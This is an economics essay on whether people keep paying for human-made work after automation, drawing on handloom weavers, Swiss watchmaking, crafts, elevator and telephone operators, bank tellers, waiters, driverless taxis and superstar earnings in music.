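Leykekhman, a mathematician, doubts that his own field can easily follow chess. Chess had decades to adjust, since computers reached master level more than ten years later than former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik had predicted. But nobody expected AI's recent advances in mathematics even a year ago. Governments and universities have also paid pure mathematicians for theorems and publications, which almost anyone can now produce with AI. "What is the product?" he asks. Few people would buy a ticket to watch someone prove a theorem, so he suggests that mathematicians put more of their effort into teaching.

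## What happened to handicrafts after mechanization

Handicrafts are a harder test of the demand for human work than chess or live music, because buyers rarely meet the maker or watch the work being done. British cotton weavers lost nearly all their work to machines, while Swiss watchmakers lost most of their jobs but later regained many of them.

### The handloom weavers

Machines at first made British weavers richer. In the late eighteenth century, factories began to spin cotton into cheap yarn, which only people could weave. The number of handloom weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 184,000 in 1806, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017). The weavers worked at home for manufacturers who supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. Allen estimates that the boom nearly doubled their earnings between 1793 and 1817.

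Those earnings also made it worthwhile to replace weavers with machines. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, about half the speed of a good weaver. It could still compete because handwoven cloth had become so expensive. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned no more relative to laborers than they did around 1770, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to break even, a speed none reached until around 1820.

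By then weavers' pay had collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put the average weekly wage at 240 pence (one pound) in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. A family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but 12 in 1833. After rent and loom repairs, it had less than 8 shillings left for food and everything else.

Yet the number of handloom weavers kept rising, to a peak of 240,000 in 1820. Power looms wove only about 10 percent of cotton cloth that year, so they probably did not cause most of the early fall in pay. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and people kept entering the trade. Pay can fall in the same way, even as employment grows, in any human service that almost anyone can provide. Power looms then took the weavers' work as well, and wove 95 percent of the cloth by 1845.

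The historian David Landes thought many weavers stayed in the trade because they would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the explanation but put more weight on the lack of other jobs. In 1820 the factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to absorb the rest. W. E. Hickson, a government commissioner, reported in 1840 that young men were leaving the trade or earning better wages, while many of the old had stayed on in hope of better times (quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*). According to Cottontown, a local history site, some mill owners kept giving work to handloom weavers after installing power looms, but these weavers were the first to be laid off.

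By 1862 only about 3,000 handloom weavers remained in the cotton industry, while its factories employed 452,000 people. The factory jobs rarely went to former handloom weavers or offered the terms they had worked under.

In Ulster, linen weavers kept their handlooms longer, although power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen. Allen attributes this to low wages, since a machine saved little money when a weaver earned a shilling a day. After the famine of the 1840s killed or drove out much of the population, wages rose and power looms spread. Low wages can therefore keep handwork going for decades, even if no one values it for being done by hand.

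Cotton does not fit well with Imas's account, in which people knew the weaver who made their shirt until factories broke this connection. Cotton made up 42 percent of British exports by 1814–16, when people still wove nearly all of it by hand, and overseas customers did not know the Lancashire families who wove their cloth. The weavers' fate is good evidence that people will not pay extra for anonymous handwork in an everyday product, but weak evidence about work in which the customer knows the maker.

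From the 1840s, English machines made almost perfect imitations of handmade lace at much lower prices. Imports of handmade lace nevertheless peaked in the 1850s and 1860s, so some customers were paying more for lace because it was handmade, even though the difference was hard to see. There were too few of them to save the English handmade lace trade, which eventually disappeared.

### Handwork as a choice

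The designer William Morris wanted to revive handwork for the sake of the people who did it. He and other admirers of the critic John Ruskin believed factories degraded workers by giving each of them one small, repetitive task. Morris helped found a decorating firm in 1861, and the wider Arts and Crafts movement took its name from an exhibition society that began in 1887.

Morris was a socialist who wanted everyone to own beautiful things, but most of his customers were rich. He reportedly complained that he spent his life "ministering to the swinish luxury of the rich". Paying craftsmen properly made handmade goods expensive for ordinary workers. If a chair takes thirty hours to make, a buyer who earns the chairmaker's wage must work thirty hours to pay for the labor, while a buyer who earns ten times as much must work three. Morris could lower the price by paying his workers less, which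 would have defeated the purpose, or by using machines. His firm did sell cheaper carpets that outside factories wove to his designs with little handwork.

Other workshops struggled to survive. The architect C. R. Ashbee founded the Guild of Handicraft in London's East End in 1888 and moved it to the Cotswolds in 1902, but it failed within a few years. Ashbee blamed competition from shops such as Liberty, which sold machine-made silver with a handmade look, and from amateurs whose private incomes let them sell cheaply. Handlooms, in Allen's words, became "play things for the artsy-craftsy middle class". The main commercial exception in Britain is Harris Tweed. By law, only cloth that islanders in the Outer Hebrides weave by hand at home may be called Harris Tweed, and the trade supports a few hundred weavers at most.

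The market for crafts has grown in recent years. The Crafts Council, a British charity, estimated that people in the United Kingdom bought about £3 billion worth in 2019, more than three times as much as in 2006 but still only about 0.2 percent of household spending. On Etsy, an online marketplace known for handmade goods, sales of about $11 billion in 2024 averaged roughly $2,000 per active seller, before costs. Those sales include vintage items and craft supplies, so the average is a poor guide to what full-time makers earn, but most sellers clearly don't make a living on Etsy.

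### How Swiss mechanical watches came back

The Swiss had over 80 percent of the world watch market in 1945, according to Works in Progress' *Watch men*. In 1969 the Japanese company Seiko introduced a wristwatch that kept time by the vibrations of a quartz crystal. Quartz watches soon became cheaper and more accurate than mechanical ones, which run on springs and gears. Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, reports that the Swiss share of world watch exports by value fell from 55 percent to about 30 percent in a decade. By 1983 two-thirds of Swiss watch industry jobs had gone.

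Quartz was only one cause. Watches by SJX's *State of the Industry* (2026) notes that the Swiss franc and gold both rose sharply after the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in 1971. This made Swiss watches more expensive abroad just as Japanese makers were gaining ground with both mechanical and quartz watches.

By 2008 the Swiss had recovered their 55 percent share of world watch export value, led by mechanical watches, which experts had expected to disappear. Raffaelli argues that the industry changed what a watch was for, selling it first as a precise instrument, then as a fashion accessory, and finally as a luxury good. Once customers stopped buying mechanical watches for their accuracy, quartz watches could no longer beat them on what customers were paying for.

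Cheap quartz watches also helped save the Swiss watch industry. Nicolas Hayek built a large business on the Swatch, a plastic quartz watch. Jean-Claude Biver, who had championed traditional craftsmanship, later said quartz had saved Swiss watchmaking. A smaller craft without a mass-market product to support it might not have lasted until tastes changed.

In 2025 Switzerland exported 14.6 million watches worth 24.4 billion Swiss francs, according to FH's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* (2026). FH is the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry. HoroStat's *Swiss Watch Export Statistics*, which republishes FH's data, gives the split:

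| Type | Watches exported | Export value (CHF) | Average export price (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 5.2 million | 20.9 billion | about 4,000 |
| Quartz and other electronic | 9.4 million | 3.5 billion | about 370 |

Mechanical watches made up just over a third of Swiss watches by number and 86 percent by value. Revolution's *What we can learn from Morgan Stanley's ninth annual Swiss watch report* notes that the total number of watches has fallen by 51 percent since 2011. But FH's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the number exported rose by 2.3 percent from a year earlier, to just over 7 million, while their value fell by 0.6 percent, to 12.2 billion francs.

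Swiss watchmaking has recovered only some of the jobs it lost. The industry had about 90,000 workers in 1970 and a little over 65,000 in September 2024, according to FH's *Swiss Watch Industry Employers’ Association*, and the number fell by 1.3 percent the following year. These are ordinary industrial jobs with bargaining rights. EPHJ's *New CLA, compensation, training and the attractiveness of the sector* (2024) reports that a collective agreement covers nearly 55,000 of the workers.

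### Is it the handwork that people pay for?

The price of a Swiss watch is a poor measure of the human premium. Even a mechanical watch may involve little handwork. Machines cut most of the parts, and they assemble Swatch's mechanical Sistem51 from start to finish. Mechanical watches are not always luxuries either. In the first half of 2026, the number of mechanical watches Switzerland exported at prices below 500 francs rose by 23.8 percent.

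Materials account for part of the price. In October 2025, precious-metal watches made up 2.5 percent of the watches exported but 40 percent of the value, according to FH. They averaged about 25,000 francs each, compared with about 800 for steel watches. Some of that difference arises because the brands that use gold most also charge more for their names and use more complicated movements.

Brand is the hardest factor to separate from the preference for human work. Rolex makes about a million watches a year with modern industrial methods, and people wait months for the popular models. A buyer could want one because skilled people inspected and adjusted it, or because his colleagues will recognize it. Export statistics don't record whether a watch was finished by hand or by machine. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would have to offer buyers two watches with the same name, metal and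 design, one finished by hand and the other by machine.

Handwork probably matters most at the top of the market. Philippe Dufour, an independent watchmaker famous for finishing parts by hand, made only about 200 of his Simplicity watches, and one sold at auction for more than 1.3 million francs in 2020. But collectors were also paying for Dufour's name and the watch's rarity, and a less famous watchmaker who worked just as carefully would earn far less.

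The recovery of Swiss watchmaking shows that an obsolete technology can support tens of thousands of decent jobs if rich people around the world come to see it as a luxury, but not that they would pay as much for human labor from an unknown brand.

### Indian handlooms and Japanese crafts

India has far more handloom workers than Britain ever had. The Indian government counted 3.5 million in its 2019–20 handloom census, including people who prepare yarn and do other supporting work. About 72 percent of the workers were women, and most lived in villages. Roughly two-thirds of weaver households had an income below 5,000 rupees a month, about $70 at the time.

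Some of this work commands a premium. Families pay a great deal for handwoven silk saris from Varanasi or Kanchipuram, especially for weddings. But many weavers compete with power looms to make cheap towels, sheets and everyday saris, and their position is closer to that of Ulster's linen weavers than Geneva's watchmakers. The government subsidizes their yarn, public agencies buy some of their cloth, and the law reserves certain products for handlooms. Power-loom owners often ignore this rule and sell imitations as handwoven. In 2006, India introduced an official Handloom Mark to help buyers identify genuine handwoven cloth.

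The number of handloom workers in India has fallen by almost half since the first handloom census in 1987–88. Pay is so low that some of those who left must have found better work.

Japan, a rich country, has had a law since 1974 to support traditional crafts such as lacquerware, pottery and kimono silk, with official recognition for each craft and grants for training and marketing. A few masters, known as Living National Treasures, each receive 2 million yen a year. Even so, employment in the recognized crafts fell from about 288,000 in 1979 to about 54,000 in 2020. Annual production fell from around 540 billion yen in 1983 to 87 billion in 2020. The pandemic lowered that last figure, but most of the decline came earlier.

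| | British cotton handlooms | Swiss watches | Indian handlooms | Japanese traditional crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak employment | 240,000 (1820) | About 90,000 (1970) | 6.7 million (1987–88, highest census count) | 288,000 (1979) |
| Employment now | 3,000 by 1862; a tiny niche today | About 65,000 (2025) | 3.5 million (2019–20) | About 54,000 (2020) |
| Who buys | Households in Britain and abroad, for ordinary clothing | By value, mainly wealthy buyers abroad | Indian households, public agencies and foreign importers | Japanese households, collectors and tourists |
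| Typical pay | £1 a week in 1806; about 6 shillings in 1830 | Industrial wages, mostly under a collective agreement | Household income below 5,000 rupees a month for about two-thirds of weavers | Sales of about 1.6 million yen a year per worker, before costs |
| Public support | Very little; Parliament rejected a minimum wage | Short-time work benefits in slumps; legal protection for "Swiss made" | Yarn subsidies, reserved products and public purchases | Official recognition and grants |

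The counts are only roughly comparable, because the Swiss figure includes people who make quartz watches and run machines, and the Indian figure includes many part-time weavers.

### Poor buyers or new goods?

Imas expects demand for handicrafts to return as people grow richer, while Trammell's argument implies that new goods will keep absorbing the extra money.

Average income in Britain is more than ten times what it was in 1820, and a machine-made shirt costs a typical worker an hour or two of pay. Most people could afford an occasional handwoven shirt if they gave up something else, such as a holiday or a new phone, but very few do. The recent growth in craft sales fits Imas's prediction, but those sales are only 0.2 percent of spending and would still be under 1 percent if they tripled again.

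Japan is stronger evidence for Trammell. Craft production there peaked in 1983, years before the economy stopped growing rapidly. As people got richer, they bought fewer handmade goods, even though the government promoted them. Many had switched to Western clothes and moved to apartments with little room for traditional furnishings, so higher incomes did not make them want more of these crafts. Cheap imports also hurt craft producers, so new goods do not explain the whole decline.

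India provides weaker evidence for or against either view. Its income per person has more than tripled since 1987 while handloom employment has fallen, but most Indians are still far too poor to ignore the price of cloth. If Imas is right, a recovery there is still to come.

Swiss watches provide some evidence for each side. Expensive mechanical watches have flourished as the number of rich people has grown, much as Imas would expect. Cheaper Swiss watches have lost ground to a new product, the smartwatch, which attracted customers who wanted something useful, while most of those who wanted a luxury kept buying Swiss watches. Analysts estimated that Apple alone sold more watches in 2019 than the whole Swiss industry.

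Economic growth does not solve Morris's problem either. If craftsmen's pay keeps up with everyone else's, a chair that takes thirty hours to make will still cost the average buyer thirty hours' pay, however rich the country becomes. Buyers will have more hours' pay to spare once food and clothing are cheap, but every new product will compete for it. Most people could afford handmade goods if makers earned much less than their customers, as many Indian weavers do, or if buyers had large incomes from something other than work.

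## Elevator operators, switchboard operators, bank tellers and waiters

Elevator operators, switchboard operators, bank tellers and waiters dealt directly with their customers, who could grow attached to them. Lancashire weavers, by contrast, rarely met the people who wore their cotton. Yet elevator and switchboard operators have almost disappeared, and banks employ fewer tellers every year. Americans still hold more than two million jobs waiting tables.

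### Elevators without operators

Early elevators needed a skilled operator, who controlled the speed and direction by hand, stopped the car carefully at each floor, and opened and closed the doors. In a broadcast carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), the elevator historian Lee Gray recounts that when riders first encountered an elevator with no operator, they stepped in, looked around and went back out to ask where he was.

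According to WLRN (2015), the automatic elevator dates from around 1900, and the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it. Distrust probably explains only part of that delay. The elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates push buttons to 1892 but automatic doors to 1948 and the first elevator without an operator to 1950. The two sources may be describing different machines, since a push-button elevator for a small apartment house is much simpler than one that can handle office-tower crowds. Many buildings kept operators because they still needed them.

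In May 1945, union members in New York voted 6,780 to 199 to strike at 5,000 loft and office buildings (Keller, 1945, *Trade Union Notes*). The elevator operators walked out that September. *Lift Workers' Strike* (Timaru Herald, 1945) reports that on the fifth day thousands were still unable to work, and the War Labor Board had just persuaded both sides to accept arbitration. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's broadcast, the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost $100 million in lost taxes.

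Elevator operators had the kind of leverage that power workers later used in Ulster, and using it gave building owners another reason to replace them. Manufacturers tried to win over nervous riders with advertisements that showed children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the car. The cars had an emergency telephone, a large red stop button and a recorded voice that told passengers to choose a floor. All this reassured riders that they were safe without offering them company, and reassurance seems to have been most of what they had wanted from the operator.

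The elevator operators' union in Chicago, which represented 4,000 people, began a campaign against automatic elevators in 1953, according to Pessimists Archive. Like the musicians' campaign against canned music, it had no lasting success. By 2015, WLRN reported, New York had very few elevator operators left.

The economist James Bessen compared the detailed occupations in the 1950 US census with those that still existed in 2010. He could attribute only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the elevator operator, according to Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because demand for them fell, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete, according to Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US*.

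Bessen counted occupations instead of workers, so an occupation that shrank by 95 percent would still count as surviving. His explanation also has little to do with customers who prefer people. In an article published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, he argues that most jobs survived because machines took over only some of their tasks. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of weaving jobs rose because cheaper cloth sold so well. Jobs would lose this protection if machines could do every task.

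### The dial telephone

In the early days of the telephone, a caller told an operator whom she wanted to reach, and the operator plugged in a wire to connect the call. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was redirecting his calls.

AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, changed over only in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) mentions that operators gave the service a human touch and that some customers were upset at having to dial for themselves. Some may have hired secretaries to place their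 calls.

But the two economists explain the long delay mainly by cost and organization. AT&T had built its whole business around operators, and it had to redesign its telephones, numbers, directories and billing before it could replace them. The savings were also much greater in big cities. An exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible pairs of callers, and operators struggled to keep up. Small towns didn't have this problem, so AT&T had less reason to automate there.

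The disappearance of switchboard operators is poor evidence about what callers wanted, because most callers had no choice. AT&T usually moved everyone in a smaller city to dial service within a few minutes. It served nearly 80 percent of American telephones by the early 1930s, so few people could switch to a rival that had kept its operators.

The switch to dial service did show what happens to workers when a common job disappears. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that adopted dial service by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not. They dated each city's changeover by searching more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and used census records from 1910 to 1940 to see who had which job. After a changeover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

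To find out what became of existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 of them for a decade, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace women whose surnames changed when they married. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighborhoods. Operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women still working, the changeover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

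Younger women who had not yet started work did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because other employers took on more typists, secretaries and restaurant staff, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of a significant drop in wages. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

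This supports the optimists' view that an economy can create new jobs after losing old ones, even if the people who lose them suffer. But like the farmhands who moved to factories, these young women found work that no machine could yet do.

### Cash machines, phones and bank tellers

Banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, and the United States had more than 400,000 of them by 2015. Bessen explains in an article for the IMF (2015) that tellers kept their jobs partly because banks opened more branches. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, which made branches cheaper to run, so the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. On these figures, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers would have become 143 branches with 1,859, a fall in teller employment of only 7 percent. Banks also wanted tellers to build relationships with customers and sell them loans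 and credit cards.

According to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, the United States had fewer than 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. The number then fell quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects 294,500 by 2035, a 13 percent drop. Data USA's *Tellers*, which counts people instead of jobs, shows a drop from 397,607 in 2014 to 248,195 in 2024.

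Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the loss of teller jobs to smartphones. A cash machine did part of the teller's work, but customers still had to go to the bank, where they might also want to talk to someone. Customers who deposit checks and pay bills on a phone have little reason to visit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a similar explanation and also expects video links to let one teller serve customers at several branches.

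Customers seem to have led the move away from bank tellers. In surveys by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US banking regulator, the share of households with a bank account that relied mainly on tellers fell from about a third in 2013 to about a fifth in 2019. The number of branches fell far less over the same period, so many people must have stopped using tellers while they still had a branch to go to. Some customers, however, lost their tellers before they were ready to give them up, because banks closed their branches.

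Some of those customers probably liked their teller, though not enough to make the trip. The customers who still visit may value tellers much more, but they lose the branch too when it has too few visitors to cover its costs.

### Why restaurants still have waiters

In 2013, 125 branches of the American restaurant chain Chili's introduced tablets that let diners order and pay at the table, and thousands of restaurants now have them. About 1.9 million Americans still work as waiters, Ozimek notes in his case for the human touch. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waiters and Waitresses* gives a higher figure of 2,284,400 for 2025, because it counts jobs and some people have more than one. Ozimek cited an official forecast that these jobs would decline by 1 percent over a decade, but the latest forecast is 2 percent growth by 2035.

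Diners may still need waiters, because no machine has yet been able to do the whole job well. A tablet can take over roughly three of the nine typical duties that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists: taking the order, sending it to the kitchen and collecting the payment. Chili's also tried robots that carried food, but stopped expanding the trial in 2022 because the robots were too slow.

Ozimek's better evidence is the difference between cheap and expensive restaurants. At Olive Garden, a mid-priced chain, diners can do everything on a tablet, but a waiter still greets them, offers to take the order and checks on them during the meal. More expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets at all, and their staff do things no diner needs, such as pulling out chairs. In a footnote to his EIG essay, Ozimek recalls visiting a restaurant that employed two men just to open the door and greet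 customers by name.

Anyone who wants only the food can order at a counter or take it home, usually for less money and without tipping. People who eat at a restaurant with waiters have therefore chosen to pay for service, although they are also paying for the cooking and the room. The waiter's company takes no extra time, because diners would spend the evening at the table anyway.

Demand for waiters has not made the job well paid. The median wage, including tips, was $16.94 an hour in May 2025, compared with $24.51 for all occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects self-service kiosks and takeout orders to reduce the need for waiters, but it still expects the number of jobs to grow.

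### Starbucks hires more baristas

Imas opens his essay on scarcity with Starbucks, which had tried to run its coffee shops with more automation and fewer workers. The company decided this was a mistake and began adding baristas. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats with getting more customers to stay.

Later results partly support him. Sales at established US stores fell in every quarter from early 2024 to mid-2025. In the last three months of 2025, they were 4 percent higher than a year earlier, and transactions were up 3 percent. But the cost of the extra staff, along with higher coffee prices and tariffs, helped reduce the company's adjusted operating margin (profit before interest and tax per dollar of sales) from about 12 cents to about 10.

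It is hard to tell how much of the growth came from human contact, because Starbucks also shortened its menu, changed its advertising and introduced software that decides the order in which baristas make drinks. More baristas also mean shorter lines, which would please even customers who don't care about human contact. More than 30 percent of US transactions are orders that customers place in the app before they arrive, and many other customers use the drive-through. The results show that Starbucks had cut more staff than its machines could replace, but not that customers would still want baristas if a machine made the coffee just as quickly.

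Starbucks could test whether customers are paying for speed or for human contact by adding the same number of workers to two groups of stores. In one group, the new workers would only make drinks behind a partition, and in the other they would also greet and talk to customers. If sales rose equally in both groups, customers were paying for speed.

### Taxis without drivers

Google engineers developing a self-driving car studied the history of the elevator, hoping to avoid another 50-year delay, WLRN reported in 2015. Their project became Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Passengers can press a button to make the car pull over or to call a support worker, much as riders in early automatic elevators could press stop or pick up the telephone.

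Waymo's fares suggest that many riders do not need a discount to give up a human driver. Obi, which compares taxi fares, collected prices in San Francisco in March and April 2025. Waymo charged an average of $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. When Obi repeated the comparison from late November 2025 to January 1, 2026, the averages were $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. The gap had narrowed, but Waymo still cost about 13 percent more than Uber.

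Tips close part of the remaining gap. A 15 percent tip would raise the average Uber fare to $20.09, which is more than Waymo charged. Riders may also have been paying for a newer car, a smoother ride or the novelty. Waymo had a limited number of cars, so it could fill them with the riders who liked them most. The fares show that a substantial group will pay at least as much to travel without a driver, but they don't show what the average rider would choose.

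In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, only 13 percent of Americans said they would trust riding in a self-driving car, and 61 percent said they would be afraid to. If they react as elevator riders did, many will change their minds after a few uneventful trips.

### When a preference for a human operator fades

People seem to hold on to human service longest when they enjoy the contact itself. Most people want to finish an elevator ride or a bank deposit quickly, but they are happy to prolong dinner in a restaurant. If this is why waiters have lasted, extra staff at Starbucks should raise sales more among customers who sit down than among those at the drive-through. However, in 2019 Uber let passengers in its more expensive cars ask the driver not to talk, so some people who could afford better service wanted less conversation. People may therefore find it easier to give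 up taxi drivers than nurses.

Fear of a machine can look like a preference for people, but it should fade with use. A taxi company could test this by following the same riders over their first ten driverless trips. If the share who ask for a human driver falls steadily, those riders were mostly worried about safety. If some still ask after ten safe trips, they probably value having a driver, and better technology will not change their minds.

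Businesses can also withdraw human service from customers who would have paid for it. AT&T's callers could not show how much they valued operators, because they had no other phone company to switch to. Elevator riders had more choice, since thousands of landlords competed for tenants and any of them could have kept operators and charged higher rents. Few did so for long, which suggests that most tenants would not have paid enough to keep the operators.

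Even then, some tenants may have lost an operator they valued. Suppose a building with 40 apartments needs five operators to cover every hour of the week, at a cost of $250,000 a year, or $6,250 per household. If 15 households would each pay $10,000 and the other 25 would pay nothing, the building can raise only $150,000, and the operators lose their jobs. Each of those 15 households would have paid more than an equal share, but none could hire an operator alone. Diners who want a waiter can avoid this problem by choosing a restaurant where the other customers want one too.

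Taxi passengers travel separately, so one can have a human driver while another takes a driverless car. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber has offered some passengers a Waymo car at the same price as a ride with a human driver and let them decline it. The share of experienced riders who decline, and how much longer they will wait for a human driver, would measure the preference for one much better than average fares do.

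## Who earns the money from human-made work

Even if people keep paying for human work, the money may support many workers or make a few rich, depending largely on how many customers each worker can serve. A waiter can look after only a few tables at a time, so diners who want table service keep about two million Americans in work. A singer can serve far more customers, because one recording can play in every restaurant in the country at once.

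### One singer or forty teachers

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people each spend $50 a year on recordings by human singers. A recording costs almost nothing to copy, so everyone can buy from the singer they like best. If they all choose the same one, she earns $50,000 and the other singers in town earn nothing.

The same 1,000 people each want a private one-hour music lesson every week. A teacher can teach 25 hours a week, so the town needs 40 teachers. If one of them becomes the favorite, she can double her fee and earn twice as much as the others, but she can still teach only 25 hours, so the other 39 keep their pupils.

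The work spreads this widely only because each pupil wants the teacher's full attention. If pupils were happy to learn in groups of ten, four teachers would be enough.

### How a small edge in talent becomes a large income

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in a 1981 article, *The Economics of Superstars*, why slightly better performers can earn far more than their rivals. A simple version of his model begins with the price a singer can charge:

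p = vz − s

Here z is the singer's talent, v is the value of the money and time listeners will give up for each unit of talent, and s is the value of the time they spend listening. Suppose v is $1 and s is $8. A singer with a talent of 10 can charge $2, and one with a talent of 11 can charge $3. Ten percent more talent raises the price by 50 percent because listening to either singer takes the same $8 worth of time.

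The better singer also gains a larger audience. Suppose reaching each additional listener gets steadily more expensive, so that a singer's most profitable audience is 1,000 listeners for each dollar she can charge per listener. A singer who can charge $2 then takes in $4,000 from 2,000 listeners, and a better singer who can charge $3 takes in $9,000 from 3,000.

Recording and broadcasting make listeners much cheaper to reach, so the best singers serve more of them and competition drives v down. If v falls to 80 cents, the singer with a talent of 10 can no longer charge anything, even though her talent hasn't changed. The other singer can still charge 80 cents, perhaps to millions of people. Economists call this a *superstar market*, where a few sellers take most of the income because each can serve a very large audience.

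However, cheap copying may not make the star rich. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, recounts an example from the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Two buyers would each pay up to $2 for the better artist's work and up to $1 for her rival's. Without copies, each artist serves one buyer, and the better artist earns $2. With free copies, she could serve both buyers. But if she charged $1.50, her rival could win them both by charging 25 cents. To keep them, she has to charge $1 each, so she still earns $2. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, also argues that small differences in quality may not produce large differences in earnings.

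### Stars who are no better than their rivals

Moshe Adler's explanation is that fans gain from following the same artist. The more people know about an artist, the more they enjoy her work, and they learn about her partly by talking to friends and reading the news. Both are easier if she is already popular. An equally talented rival cannot win over her fans by charging less, because their friends aren't talking about him.

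In Adler's account, stardom can begin with luck. Listeners choose among equally good artists more or less at random, one happens to attract slightly more of them, and others join her audience because it is bigger. Listeners may then conclude that she was the most talented from the start, because they know her work best.

Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied a major piano competition in Belgium where the organizers drew the order of playing at random. They found that the order affected who did well, and that those who did well had more successful careers. This suggests that luck in the draw helped some careers, though only among pianists good enough to enter.

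The two theories differ on how AI could affect human stars. If audiences follow talent, they should switch to a program that sings better, but if they follow whoever their friends follow, an established human star has some protection. A popular AI singer would have the same protection. Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) describes Xania Monet, an AI creation that reached the top 30 of a Billboard radio chart in 2025 and reportedly attracted a $3 million advance.

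### People who try and fail

In *Winner-Take-All Markets*, Frank and Cook argue that contests for a few very well-paid careers waste talent as well as increasing inequality. Suppose 100 people give up jobs that pay $40,000 to compete for a single career worth $5 million. If their chances are equal, each can expect $50,000 on average, so competing looks sensible. Yet the winner would probably be nearly as good if only 50 people had competed, and the other 50 could have done $2 million worth of work elsewhere.

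Robert Frank and Philip Cook wanted governments to make the top rewards less attractive. Rosen doubted that the waste was large, because he thought people quickly learned their chances and quit if the odds were bad. Ackerman (2000), in *New Paths to the Top*, faults Frank and Cook for offering too many explanations of why these markets were spreading, but thinks economists should have paid them more attention.

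The waste depends on what the people who fail could have done instead. If machines did almost all other work, an aspiring singer would give up very little by trying. Society would lose less from each failure, but many more people might compete for the same few places.

### What performers and writers earn

Income from work that requires a human presence can still go mostly to a few people. At concerts, loudspeakers and stadiums let one performer play to tens of thousands. The top 1 percent of artists took 26 percent of concert revenue in 1982 and 56 percent in 2003, according to figures from Marie Connolly and Alan Krueger quoted by Econlib (2007). In *The Economics of the International Live Music Business*, Krueger (2018) put their share at 60 percent in 2017, when the bottom 95 percent shared 15 percent. His database covered more concerts over time, so part of the increase may come from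 counting more small acts.

Krueger also reported a 2018 survey of 1,227 musicians. Among those who earned anything from playing live, median live income ranged by genre from $4,000 to $10,000 a year. Most respondents were clients of MusiCares, a charity that helps musicians in difficulty, so the typical musician may have earned more.

Recorded music is also very unequal. Streaming services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025, and 88 percent of them had 1,000 plays or fewer that year, according to Luminate. Only about 0.2 percent had between 1 million and 50 million plays, but those tracks accounted for nearly half of all listening. Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) gives the royalties from the largest service:

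| Yearly royalties from Spotify | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 |
| Over $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 |
| Over $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 |
| Over $1 million | 460 | 1,540 |
| Over $10 million | 10 | 80 |

About 13 million people have uploaded music to Spotify, so the median uploader generates far less than $1,000. Most are hobbyists, but Spotify estimates that 250,000 are professionals or hope to be. Its 100,000th-highest earner generated about $7,300, so the median artist in that group must have generated less. Record companies, distributors and publishers may take a share before the artist gets anything. Spotify accounts for about 30 percent of the world's revenue from recorded music, so an artist who generates $7,300 there might generate around $24,000 from all recordings.

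The number of artists generating more than $10 million has grown fastest, but by another measure the gap between the stars and the next tier has narrowed. Spotify (2026) reports that the artist in 100,000th place generated only about $350 in 2015. The amount generated at that rank has since increased twentyfold, about three times the growth for the artist in tenth place. But 100,000th place is still in the top 1 percent of uploaders, so this is little evidence of how the rest have fared.

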